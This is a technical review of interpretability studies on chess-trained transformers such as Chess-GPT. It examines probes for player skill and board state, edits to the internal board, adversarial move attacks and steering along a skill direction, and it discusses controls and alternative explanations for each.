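Probes decode player skill most accurately at the last layer, but decode the board most accurately about three quarters of the way through the network. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill while it computes the board and a range of possible moves, and that this estimate then influences which move the final layers select. The probe results fit this account but can't establish it, because the last layer also holds the network's prediction of the next character. That prediction should differ between strong and weak players, so the skill probe could be detecting part of it.

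Leaving out the middle band makes the accuracy much higher than it would be for typical players. Even the closest members of the two groups are 500 points apart, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of 95% under the Elo formula.

By a rough calculation, if players' skill follows the bell curve with a standard deviation of 270 points, an estimate with an average error of 150 would sort the two outer groups correctly about 92% of the time, close to Karvonen's result. The same estimate would put only about 75% of all players on the correct side of the average. So the classification probe probably finds about as much information as the regression, and its accuracy looks more impressive mainly because it leaves out the players between the two groups, who are harder to classify.

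The relative size of the two groups also matters, but Karvonen doesn't report it. On the same bell curve, the weaker group would contain about three quarters of the players, so a probe that always predicted "weak" would be about 75% accurate. The untrained networks scored lower than that, which suggests the groups were more evenly balanced, but without the proportions it's hard to tell how far above chance 70% is.

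### What the probe may be reading

Many features of a game vary with the players' ratings, and a linear probe will use any that help. The most relevant is move quality. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes earlier methods that estimate a player's strength by measuring how far their moves deviate from optimal play. A single move usually provides little evidence. In one of Omori and Tadepalli's sample games, White puts a knight where a bishop can take it, and the network's estimate of White's rating falls only from 1255 to 1241.

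Black's moves may also help the probe estimate White's rating, because Lichess pairs players of similar ability, as *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) explains. The probe might then be detecting the overall level of play. Games between players of very different ability would show whether it measures White's skill.

Openings are another possible cue. If strong players favour certain openings, the probe could predict skill from the opening alone. Comparing strong and weak players who chose the same opening would remove this cue.

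The speed of the game also makes skill harder to infer. Lichess players have a separate rating for each time format, and a blunder in a one-minute game is weaker evidence of low skill than the same blunder in a long one. When predicting ratings from moves alone, Omori and Tadepalli's model had an average error of 185 points in classical games, the slowest format, and 274 in bullet games, where each player has less than three minutes. Chess-GPT isn't given the speed, but estimating it would help it predict moves. A direction that represents careful play could therefore reflect both speed and skill, and Karvonen doesn't report results by time format.

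The text of a game contains clues to player skill that require no knowledge of the board. PGN marks each capture with an "x" and each check with a "+", so a probe could use how often these occur. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) builds a separate n-gram model for each skill group. Each model predicts from at most four preceding tokens, without access to the position. Assigning a game to the group whose model gives it the highest probability would estimate skill from local text patterns alone. This would be a useful baseline for the Chess-GPT probe.

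A game's final length can't be a direct cue, because the network has processed only the moves up to the point where the probe reads its activations. Length does affect the sample, which excludes games that end before turn 25, including any that a weak player loses quickly.

The ratings are imperfect labels. A new Lichess account starts at 1500, below the 1550 cut-off, so a strong player who has just joined is labeled weak. If the probe correctly classifies that player as strong, the result counts as an error.

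### The odd baseline and the missing controls

Skill probes on the untrained networks become more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen couldn't explain. One possible reason is that attention mixes information from different places in the text even when its weights are random. After one layer, the vector at turn 30 might contain a rough count of the characters so far. Later layers would mix these vectors again, adding traces of short combinations of characters. A probe could get some information about skill from these counts without the network having learned anything. This explanation is untested, but fitting a probe directly to character counts would be an easy check.

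An untrained network is also a weak control because it doesn't track the board. The probe on Chess-GPT might do better than one on an untrained network just because it can use an accurate board to pick up missing pieces or an exposed king. A skill probe therefore needs to be compared with one fitted to the raw position, as *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* does for its pin probe.

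Karvonen already had a network that could help separate these possibilities. Alongside Chess-GPT he trained a 16-layer model on games in which Stockfish played White at a rating of 3200, against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200. White's strength never varied, so this network had no reason to estimate it, but it still represented the board with 99.2% accuracy. In Karvonen's results table, the skill entry for this model is "N/A". If a skill probe on this network worked as well on human games as it does on Chess-GPT, the information would probably be a by-product of tracking the board. (Black's strength did vary, so the control wouldn't be perfect.)

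Accuracy at different stages of the game would also be informative. A player's skill hardly changes within one game, so an estimate that accumulates evidence should improve as the game goes on. Karvonen gives a single accuracy figure for turns 25 to 35 combined.

The cleanest control is to change the skill level while keeping the positions fixed. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does this with Maia-2, a network that takes ratings as input. Chess-GPT doesn't allow it, because an experimenter can only change the evidence about skill by changing the moves.

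### Skill and path independence

If the residual stream were strictly path independent, as Davis and colleagues concluded for their chess model, it couldn't hold a skill estimate based on past moves.

Consider two short games:

- 1.e4 d6 2.Qg4 Nc6 3.Qd1
- 1.e4 d6 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Ng1

Both games end in the same position, with the same castling rights. In the first game, White put the queen where a bishop could take it for free, and Black didn't take it. In the second, White wasted two moves but risked nothing. A predictor that accounts for player skill should predict weaker play from both sides after the first game. A network whose activations depended only on the position would make the same predictions after both games.

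Gillin (2026) makes the same exception in *ChessGPT*, describing chess as a game in which only the current position matters "aside from modeling player behavior".

If an activation vector is a function of the position alone, it can't contain more information about skill than the position does. But after thirty moves, the position may reveal a lot. Karvonen's probe labels almost all games with random openings as weak, and the strange positions alone might explain this. His accuracy figures therefore don't prove that Chess-GPT uses the history of the game to estimate skill. A probe fitted to the board alone would show how much the position reveals. If the best possible estimate from the board were less accurate than the probe on Chess-GPT, the extra accuracy would have to come from the history.

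The conflict mostly disappears if the residual stream is only approximately path independent, and high cosine similarities can't show more than that. Suppose the vectors for two games share a component of length 1 and differ only along a skill direction, where one has +0.2 and the other −0.2. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, but a linear probe could easily tell them apart.

A skill direction would have been useful for Davis and colleagues' model to learn, because its training games came from players rated from 700 to over 3000, but they didn't look for one. Fitting a skill probe and then testing it within groups of games that reach the same position would address both questions. This would be difficult in practice because positions recur mostly in the opening, when the moves so far give little evidence of skill.

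### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have replicated the skill probe in another transcript-trained model. Karvonen trained the 8-layer and 16-layer networks on the same games, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that other models would give the same result. When Walker and Lyons summarised earlier work in 2026, Karvonen's paper was the only one they cited on representations of player skill.

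Other related projects did not test whether player strength can be decoded. Gillin fitted seven kinds of probe to a 12-layer model trained on game transcripts, for properties ranging from whose turn it is to tactical themes such as forks, but not for rating. Learning to infer skill would also have helped that model less, since both players in all of its roughly 40,000 training games were rated at least 1800. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) takes games as sequences of moves, but it receives both players' ratings at the start, so it doesn't have to infer them.

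*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, by HaileyStormC, reports the nearest result. The project trained a 50-million-parameter Mamba model, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, on game records. Linear probes on this model predicted a chess engine's evaluation of the position, the change in that evaluation after the model's latest move, and the balance of material. The change in evaluation measures the quality of a single move, and a skill estimate would need to combine this measure across moves. But the change correlated strongly with the evaluation itself, especially after move 15, so the probe may not have been detecting move quality separately. The moves were also the model's own, so the result doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a strong player from a weak one.

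## Editing the model's internal board

Karvonen tested whether Chess-GPT uses its internal board to choose its moves, which an accurate probe doesn't show. He deleted single pieces from that board and checked whether the model's moves then suited a board without them.

### Deleting one piece

Suppose the network is about to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen takes the weight vector that the c2 probe uses to detect "my pawn", scales it to a fixed length and subtracts it from the residual stream. He leaves the game record unchanged, so the text still implies that the pawn is on c2. He then samples five moves from the network's probabilities and counts those that would be legal if c2 were empty. He repeats this for 5,000 positions, and the table gives the percentage of legal moves.

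| | Real board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16-layer model, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16-layer model, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8-layer model, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8-layer model, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Without the edit, nearly all the network's moves are legal on the real board. Only about 41% are legal on the altered board, where Karvonen has removed a piece, because the network usually moves that piece. With the edit, the share of moves legal on the altered board rises to 92.0% in the 16-layer model and 90.4% in the 8-layer model.

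At the same time, the share of moves that are legal on the real board falls to 85.4% and 81.8%. In Karvonen's example, a queen moves from d3 to c2, which is legal only if the c2 pawn is gone.

These illegal moves are some of the best evidence in the experiment. A vector that only discouraged the network from moving the c2 pawn would also raise the share of legal moves on the altered board, but it wouldn't lead other pieces to move onto c2 or through it. In the 16-layer model, 92.0% of moves are legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% of all moves, or 45% of those illegal on the real board, are legal only if the piece is missing. In the 8-layer model, the same arithmetic gives at least 8.6% of all moves, or 47% of the illegal ones. General damage to the network would rarely produce so many illegal moves that would be legal with the piece gone.

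The edit does have side effects. After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probes also detected the other pawns less distinctly. Let $v$ be the unit vector for "my pawn on c2" and $w$ the probe vector for "my pawn on d2". Subtracting $\alpha v$ from the residual stream changes the d2 pawn's score by

$$-\alpha\, w \cdot v,$$

which is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. Chess-GPT's probes have 832 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Pawns on nearby squares may overlap more than most, since Lee and colleagues found that neighbouring squares tend to have similar vectors in Othello-GPT.

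Karvonen used one scale for all positions in each model. When he instead tried a range of scales for every move, he found one that led to legal moves about 98% of the time. He treats this as an estimate of the upper bound. The choice of scale depends on the outcome, and each extra attempt is another chance to get legal moves by luck.

He also tried to calculate the scale in advance. If $A$ is the activation vector, $P$ the probe vector and $V$ the vector to subtract, then subtracting $sV$ changes the probe's score from $A \cdot P$ to $A \cdot P - s(V \cdot P)$. To bring the score to a target $t$, he set

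$$s = \frac{A \cdot P - t}{V \cdot P}.$$

Scaling the edit to bring the probe's output to −10 worked well, but it was still one or two percentage points worse than using a fixed scale. Evidently, producing the same probe output every time is not quite the right edit for the later layers. Adding the "empty square" vector as well as subtracting the pawn vector also worked, but no better than subtraction alone.

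### Which layer to edit

Karvonen's best edit of the 8-layer model changes the residual stream at four layers. A single layer is nearly enough if it is the right one and the scale is larger:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board (%) | Difference from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
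| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

(Karvonen's text assigns the 85.5% to layer 4, probably because the text counts layers from zero and the table counts from one.)

The figure is 41.0% with no edit, so editing at the first two layers makes the result worse. The network hasn't finished computing the board at those layers, so the probe's direction is unreliable there, and every later layer uses the damaged vector.

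The edit at the last layer leaves the network close to where it started. Only the unembedding comes after that layer, so subtracting $\alpha v$ changes the log-odds of two characters $a$ and $b$ by

$$-\alpha\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot v,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their rows of the unembedding (leaving out the final rescaling of the vector). A board direction can affect the move at this point only if it overlaps with the directions that separate characters. The 42.5% suggests that there is little useful overlap.

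Probes read the board best at layer 6 of this model, slightly later than the best layer for editing. If that 6 is also counted from zero, the gap is two layers instead of one. Some gap makes sense, because an edit needs later layers to use the changed board, while a probe needs only the finished board. But the difference is small and comes from a single network.

Davis and colleagues give no results for edits at individual layers, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds in their model. Their probes were most accurate at layers 6 to 8 of 12 and still classified 94% of squares correctly at layer 12. If their model resembles Chess-GPT, editing the board at layer 12 would not change the move, even though probes can still read the board there.

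### Edits in a second chess model

Davis and colleagues edited their own 12-layer model in much the same way. They found the square that the model rated most likely as its next token, looked up the piece $z$ on that square $s$, and set $u$ to the negative of the probe's vector for that piece there. They then replaced the residual-stream vector $x$ with

$$x' = x + \eta\,\frac{\lVert \text{LayerNorm}(x)\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\,u.$$

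LayerNorm is the transformer's standard rescaling of a vector. The fraction makes the added vector as long as the rescaled activation, and $\eta$ multiplies that length. Davis and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.5$. Much smaller values had little effect, and values above about 5 made the model produce nonsense.

To score the result, they introduced legal move probability mass. Let $y_v$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$, and let $G_B$ be the set of tokens that can form part of a legal move on board $B$. The measure is

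$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v .$$

This measure uses all of the model's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which moves are sampled. It is also more lenient than Karvonen's count of legal moves, because each token in this model names only one square, which is half of a move.

Without an edit, the model puts 99.7% of its probability on tokens that are legal on the real board and 41.0% on tokens that are legal on the board without the piece. The second figure is almost the same as Karvonen's baseline. Davis and colleagues explain that their model gives its most likely move about 60% of the probability on average, and that this move becomes illegal when the piece is removed. After the edit, the model puts an average of 88.8% of its probability on tokens that are legal on the altered board. Davis and colleagues call this an 88% success rate in their abstract, but it is an average probability,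 not the share of edits that worked.

They also ran a control that Karvonen doesn't report, using a random vector of the same length. It left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector, so the vector's length can't explain the effect.

Another control added the model's own activation vector from six tokens later in the game. Although this vector contains information about a real board, move legality fell to 55.0% on the original board and reached only 62.0% on the later one. A whole activation vector holds much more than the board, and adding it to another one mixes two positions.

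One example shows that edits can add pieces too. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gave 75.8% to capturing Black's d5 pawn with the pawn on e4. Davis and colleagues combined four probe vectors:

$$u = W_{d7}[p] + W_{e5}[p] - W_{d5}[p] - W_{e7}[p]$$

where $W_s[p]$ is the vector for a black pawn on square $s$. This moves one black pawn back to d7 and another forward to e5, as if Black had answered with e7e5. White's e4 pawn then has no legal move, and the model gave it almost no probability. It gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn instead. That is legal, but human players in this position most often bring out the knight to f3. The edited model had left the old position behind without fully adopting the habits that go with the new one.

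The best scale depends on the stage of the game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried values of $\eta$ from 0 to 2 on the first 25 moves of 500 games. The centre of the range that worked roughly followed

$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

for move $x$. This gives 0.56 for $x = 1$ and about 0.30 from $x = 5$ onwards. The range also narrowed as the game went on. With a well-chosen scale, legal move probability mass averaged 92%, so the fixed value of 0.5 in the later study was probably a little too large for most positions.

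The method comes from Othello, where *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* added probe directions at every layer. Lee and colleagues later reduced errors in Othello-GPT's predicted moves to almost zero, even when they changed several discs at once. They counted both illegal moves the model still predicted and legal moves it missed, while neither chess study checks for missed moves. But Lee and colleagues searched for the best scales separately for each of 1,000 test positions, so their result is more comparable to Karvonen's 98% than to his 92%.

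A successful edit doesn't prove that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses, because a vector that points only partly in that direction can apparently be enough. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several variants of Othello and used the probe for one variant to edit boards in another. This worked nearly as well as using that variant's own probe, even for two variants whose probe vectors were only moderately similar.

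### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's decoder, which rebuilds activations from dictionary features, can also turn directions among those features into directions in the residual stream. This provides another source of vectors for editing. Davis and colleagues obtained such vectors by fitting a linear probe to the features and by taking the difference between the average features of positions with and without a given piece.

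Their abstract compares an 88% success rate for the original linear probes with 41% for the autoencoders. The model reaches 41.0% with no edit, so the autoencoder vectors did almost nothing. Both methods gave a statistically significant improvement, but with more than 400,000 test edits even a trivial improvement can be significant.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) compared linear probes with autoencoders on Chess-GPT. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the best autoencoders scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, against 0.98 for linear probes. They scored only 0.48 for coverage, which measures how well single features match single properties of the board. The features can therefore contain most of the board without any one of them representing a piece on a square, and deleting a piece requires a feature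 that comes close to doing so. This limitation may reflect these particular autoencoders more than the technique.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* is more favourable to autoencoders in Othello-GPT, reporting that they find more distinctive and better separated features than linear probes do. However, that comparison is about reading the network, and a feature can be easy to interpret without being useful for editing.

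### Attacking the network through its board

Balogh and Jelasity present the main evidence against a causal role for the internal board in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess models on games in UCI notation, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. Each model has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Three datasets contain random legal games, one contains high-quality games, and the other two are Karvonen's Stockfish games and his 16 million Lichess games.

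Half of the models learned to predict the next token, as Chess-GPT does. The others learned to spread their probability evenly over all legal next tokens. Some models in each half also trained together with a linear board probe, so that training rewarded activations from which the probe could read the board.

Every probe reads the last layer. A single probe covers both players' moves and labels pieces as white or black. On the ordinary next-token model for Lichess games, the probe classified 97.0% of squares correctly, or about two errors per board. Training the probe and the model together raised accuracy to almost 100%.

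Balogh and Jelasity then played White against each model, choosing legal moves to provoke illegal replies. They began from 1,000 openings from the training games. One attack picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another picks the move that maximizes the board probe's error. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, corrupting this board should often lead to illegal moves.

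The attack on illegal replies succeeded in about 39% of games against the Lichess next-token model, compared with 10.7% for random white moves and only about 6% for the attack on the probe. The probe attack did make the probe less accurate, so its failure wasn't due to choosing the wrong moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also examined the illegal moves that the probe attack produced. For the same model, only 19.3% of them were legal on the board decoded by the probe. (The paper's text and the table's caption define this figure in opposite ways, but only the caption's definition fits the argument.) In the other four fifths of cases, the decoded board was accurate enough to rule out the model's move.

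Balogh and Jelasity then compared two gradients at the last layer, one showing how changes to the activation would alter the next-token prediction error and the other how they would alter the probe's error. The average cosine similarity was 0.034 in the Lichess next-token model and lower in all the others, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. From this and the weak attack, they conclude that the probed boards have no causal role in next-token prediction in most of the models.

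### Layer, data or measure

The layer explains a large part of the conflict. The gradient of the next-token error at the last layer is

$$g = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of token $c$, $y_c$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest, and $w_c$ is the token's row of the unembedding. (This again leaves out the final rescaling.) So $g$ is always a weighted sum of token directions. The probe's gradient is a weighted sum of board directions. If the two are perpendicular, then the board directions don't overlap with the token directions at the last layer. This leaves open whether earlier layers used the board to work out which tokens should be likely.

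Karvonen's single-layer edits gave results consistent with Balogh and Jelasity's on this point. Deleting a piece at the last layer of the 8-layer model has almost no effect on the model's moves, but the same deletion three layers earlier works 85.5% of the time, so someone who fitted a probe only at the last layer would miss this.

Joint training makes the probe almost perfect but the moves no more reliable, which fits the same account. A model can make the probe accurate by keeping a perfect copy of the board at the last layer, in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. In several of the jointly trained models, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients rounds to 0.000.

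*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports an activation-swapping experiment on a 28-layer language model trained by reinforcement learning. Replacing the activations at layer 25 with those from a second board position changed the model's answer to the second position's best move in 66 of 100 cases. Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. By layer 25 the activations may already contain the chosen move as well as the board, so the swap isn't a test of the board representation alone.

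Training data can't explain the conflict over causality. One of Balogh and Jelasity's datasets is the same collection of Lichess games that Karvonen used, and their gradients were nearly perpendicular for both random and human games. The network and notation are also unlikely explanations. Davis and colleagues got their edits to work in a model with the same depth and width as Balogh and Jelasity's, which also read UCI moves one square at a time, though they trained it on about six times as many games.

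The training data affects how easily the attacks succeed. The attack on illegal replies succeeded against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, far more often than against the Lichess model. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the Lichess model's apparent resistance to its preference for good moves, which keeps the game close to familiar positions. When they began with 60 random moves instead of a normal opening, the attack's success rate against that model rose from about 39% to 86%. Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report edits on such random positions, so their editing success rates may apply only to ordinary play.

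The measures also differ in what counts as failure. An attack succeeds if it forces a single error at any point in a long game. The Lichess next-token model makes legal moves 99.85% of the time, and at that rate a player making 70 moves would break the rules at least once in about 10% of games, even without an opponent looking for weaknesses. An attack also succeeds if the model predicts the end of the game too early. When Balogh and Jelasity had the opponent play the moves this model rated most likely, the model failed this way in 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%.

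Many illegal moves don't require an error in the model's internal board. Balogh and Jelasity sort illegal moves into seven types and clearly trace only two to a mistaken board: moving a piece that isn't there and moving an opponent's piece. More common errors include moving a piece that can't legally move and jumping over other pieces. A network that represented every piece correctly could still make these errors by misapplying the rules. That would also explain why the model's move is so often illegal on the probed board.

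The attack on the probe also changes the game without directly editing the network's activations, so as a causal test it can't separate errors in the network's board from errors in the probe's reading of it. The probe already misreads two squares per board, so the attacker can exploit many errors that may not exist in the network. Some of these errors could come from using one set of white and black labels for both players, which earlier work on Othello found harder to decode.

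The evidence therefore suggests that the internal board has a causal role in the middle layers, at least in positions close to human games, and little direct effect at the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity have published their models, so researchers could check this by fitting probes at every layer and deleting pieces there. If the deletions also failed in the middle layers, that would contradict Karvonen's results.

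## Steering the model along the skill direction

Karvonen edited Chess-GPT's skill estimate by pushing its activations towards those of strong or weak players, then measured how often it won against Stockfish. Removing a piece from the internal board can be tested by checking which moves the model treats as legal, but the legal moves don't depend on a player's skill, so the skill edit needed a different measure.

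### Two ways to build a skill vector

The skill probe has two lists of 512 weights, $p_{\text{high}}$ and $p_{\text{low}}$, and separates players rated above 2050 from those rated below 1550. (The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* takes these groups from the top and bottom sixths of White's ratings. They are therefore about equal in size, and guessing would be right about half the time.) The probe ends in a softmax, so its log-odds are

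$$\ln\frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})} = (p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}})\cdot x .$$

The probe-derived skill vector is the difference $p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}$. Among vectors of the same length, it raises the probe's log-odds of high versus low skill the most when added to $x$. Adding only $p_{\text{high}}$ or subtracting only $p_{\text{low}}$ also worked, but doing both worked best. This may be because the subtraction removes any component the two vectors share, which has no effect on the probe's answer.

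Karvonen computed the contrastive vector by averaging the activations between turns 25 and 35 separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then subtracting the weak average $\mu_{\text{weak}}$ from the strong average $\mu_{\text{strong}}$.

The two vectors need not point the same way. If the activations in both groups followed bell curves with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the ideal probe would use the direction

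$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{strong}} - \mu_{\text{weak}}).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each group. The contrastive vector keeps every average difference between the groups, including any that come from openings or time formats. It is therefore a worse detector of skill, but it may be a better steering vector because it points from typical weak games to typical strong ones.

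### Where the vector is added, and how strongly

As before, steering is vector addition, $x' = x + \alpha p$, where $p$ is now the skill vector. A positive $\alpha$ steers the network towards strong play, and a negative one towards weak play. Karvonen adds $\alpha p$ to a constant term in each chosen layer, so it applies at every character of the game record, including the move numbers and the opponent's moves. Steering worked at all stages of the game, although the data for $p$ came from turns 25 to 35.

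These settings gave the best results:

| | Contrastive, layers | Contrastive, $\alpha$ | Probe-derived, layers | Probe-derived, $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer, up | 4–7 | 0.1 | 5–7 | 0.6 |
| 16-layer, up | 11–15 | 0.1 | 13–15 | 2.5 |
| 8-layer, down | 3–7 | −0.2 | 5–7 | −1.2 |
| 16-layer, down | 1–15 | −0.1 | 7–15 | −1.1 |

The layers are probably counted from zero, which would make 7 and 15 the last layers. The scales of the two methods aren't comparable, because Karvonen rescaled the probe-derived vectors to length one but didn't rescale the contrastive vectors.

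The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* suggests that a contrastive scale of 0.1 adds roughly the full difference between the average activations for strong and weak games at each layer where it is applied. For each game, the code sums the activations at the full stops before White's moves, from about turn 25 onwards. It then divides by the number of games but not by the number of turns. With about ten such turns per game, the vector would be about ten times the difference between the averages, and the scale of 0.1 would reduce it to about one. The intervention adds the scaled vector at five consecutive layers of the 16-layer model, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. By the last layer, the total could be around five times the difference, unless the layers in between cancel some of it.

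In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, the 2024 blog post that became this part of the paper, Karvonen writes that simple addition worked better than everything else he tried, including gradient descent and vector projection.

### Results against Stockfish

Each win rate below comes from 5,000 games against Stockfish 16 at level 0. Karvonen limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move, rather than the tenth of a second he allowed in his main tests, which may be why the unsteered networks score slightly higher here. Half the games began from the normal starting position, and the other half after 20 random moves. The steering vectors are contrastive. The last two columns show the changes in win rate converted to rating points with the Elo formula.

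| | No steering (%) | Steered up (%) | Steered down (%) | Elo change, up | Elo change, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 | +23 | −492 |
| 8-layer, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 | +36 | −491 |
| 16-layer, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 | +232 | −202 |
| 8-layer, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 | +155 | −279 |

After a random start, steering toward higher skill multiplies the 16-layer model's win rate by 2.6 and doubles the 8-layer model's. In these games, steering in either direction changes the rating by a similar amount. From the normal start, steering toward lower skill lowers the rating by about 490 points, while steering toward higher skill raises it very little.

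The small gains from the normal start are also the least certain. With 5,000 games, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the 16-layer model's gain of 2.7 points is about three standard errors of the difference. But Karvonen chose the layers and scales by trial and reports the best result for each configuration. If he had tried twenty settings that had no effect, with 5,000 games each, the best win rate would be about 1.2 points too high on average by chance. He writes that the method worked across a range of settings and that he didn't search exhaustively, but he doesn't say whether the final figures come from games that weren't used to choose the settings. The gains after a random start, 26.5 and 15.6 points, are much too large for this selection to explain.

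After a random start, the probe-derived vectors gave win rates of at most 42.2% in the 16-layer model and 24.7% in the 8-layer model. For the 16-layer model, this is almost as good as the contrastive result. When Karvonen steered down from the normal start, the probe-derived vectors reduced the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, further than the contrastive vectors did. He states that contrastive activations were more successful in every skill test, which doesn't fit these results if success at steering down means losing more games.

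### Why the gain is largest after random moves

Chess-GPT was trained to predict the next character, not to win. People who open with 20 random moves are probably weak players, so a good model should predict more weak moves after such an opening. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* compares this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that gave nonsense answers to nonsense questions but could call the questions nonsense if the prompt gave it that option.

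To test whether Chess-GPT plays worse after random openings because its estimate of the players' skill is low, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with such openings. The probe labelled 99.4% of them as weak play. If this explanation is right, Chess-GPT can play better than it does in these games, and steering it toward higher skill restores some of the lost ability by raising the skill estimate.

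Steering recovers about half of the win rate lost to the random moves, 50% in the 16-layer model and 46% in the 8-layer model. The blog post leaves open whether the rest is lost because the networks play poorly in unfamiliar positions or because the intervention could be better. Unfamiliar positions probably explain some of the remaining loss, since the networks in Walker and Lyons's benchmark tracked random games less accurately than human ones. Running the board probe on games with random openings would show whether Chess-GPT also tracks the board less accurately in them.

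Karvonen suggests that steering toward higher skill helps little in games from the normal starting position because the average Lichess rating in the training data, 1,690, is already above Chess-GPT's own strength. He reasons that the network isn't imitating players weaker than itself, so it has little unused ability. The comparison is shaky because the ratings are on different scales. The unsteered 16-layer model's win rate implies a rating of about 1,440 on Stockfish's scale, but Lichess ratings run a few hundred points higher than those of other sites, so the model could be about as strong as the average player in its training data.

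The conclusion may still be right. If the vector makes Chess-GPT imitate players rated above 2050, the model should gain hundreds of points as long as it can find their moves. It gains 23 to 36, which suggests that it mostly can't find them.

The large drop when steering down from the normal start is harder to interpret. Players rated below 1550 would need to average about 1,200 for imitation alone to explain a 490-point drop, so the vector may be pushing the network past typical weak play or damaging it more generally. Karvonen made sure that more than 98% of the steered networks' moves were still legal, but this only rules out severe damage. The unsteered 16-layer model makes illegal moves about 0.2% of the time, so a 2% limit allows about ten times as many. The gains after a random start are better evidence because damaging a network rarely makes it play better.

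Another 50-million-parameter transformer, trained by HaileyStormC, lost less strength after random moves. Its win rate fell from 71.2% to 42.4% when games began with 20 random moves, playing against a version of the neural-network chess engine lc0 slightly weaker than Stockfish level 0. That fall is about 210 rating points, compared with about 420 for Karvonen's 16-layer model. HaileyStormC credits cleaner data and the use of Lichess games instead of Stockfish games, but Karvonen's model also learned from Lichess games. Imitation might explain the difference. White won every game in HaileyStormC's training data, even after opening badly, so a strange opening would be weaker evidence of bad play to come.

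### Other explanations for the gain

A random opening can leave one side far ahead, which would pull the win rates of unequal players towards 50%. That can't explain a fall from 69.6% to 16.7%, because it wouldn't push a win rate below 50%. Random openings also don't seem to hurt the stronger player in general, since Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves.

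The vector might just sharpen the network's probabilities, so that it plays its most probable move more often and makes fewer random errors. Lowering the sampling temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, has the same effect. If a lower temperature helped the unsteered network as much as the vector does, there would be less reason to interpret the vector as skill. However, HaileyStormC's adaptation of Karvonen's match script makes the first attempt at each move with a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely character. If Karvonen's matches used the same setting, further sharpening would change almost nothing.

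The gain could also come from fewer illegal moves. Karvonen doesn't report how often the unsteered networks make illegal moves after a random start, so it's unclear how much room there was to improve. The effect of an illegal move also depends on the match rules. If 98% of a player's moves are legal and the first illegal one loses the game, the player would get through forty moves only 45% of the time. HaileyStormC's games end only after five failed attempts at the same move, which makes such losses much rarer. Restricting the network to legal moves, both with and without steering, would remove this explanation.

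A harder explanation to rule out is that random openings push the activations outside the range in which the later layers work well. Weak players' games may be more like random ones than strong players' games are, so adding the skill vector could bring the activations back towards normal even if the later layers didn't treat it as skill. One way to test this would be to build a vector that captures the shift but contains little skill:

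$$u = \mu_{\text{weak, normal opening}} - \mu_{\text{random opening}}$$

The probe labels both groups as weak. If adding $u$ restored as many wins as the skill vector does, the gain would probably come from undoing the shift. Karvonen doesn't report a test like this.

The steered layers also seem to include the last one. As with the board edits, a vector added there shifts the log-odds between characters by roughly the same amounts in every position. For example, it could make "x" more likely everywhere, which would encourage captures. Such a shift would favor good and bad captures alike, so it's unlikely to raise the rating by 232 points. Steering only the earlier layers would test this.

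### Controls that would separate these explanations

As checks, Karvonen reversed the sign of the vector, built it in two different ways, compared two kinds of opening and required the steered networks to make mostly legal moves. He reports no skill test with random vectors of the same length, a control that Davis and colleagues ran for their board edits. He also does not report whether a lower temperature would produce the same gain.

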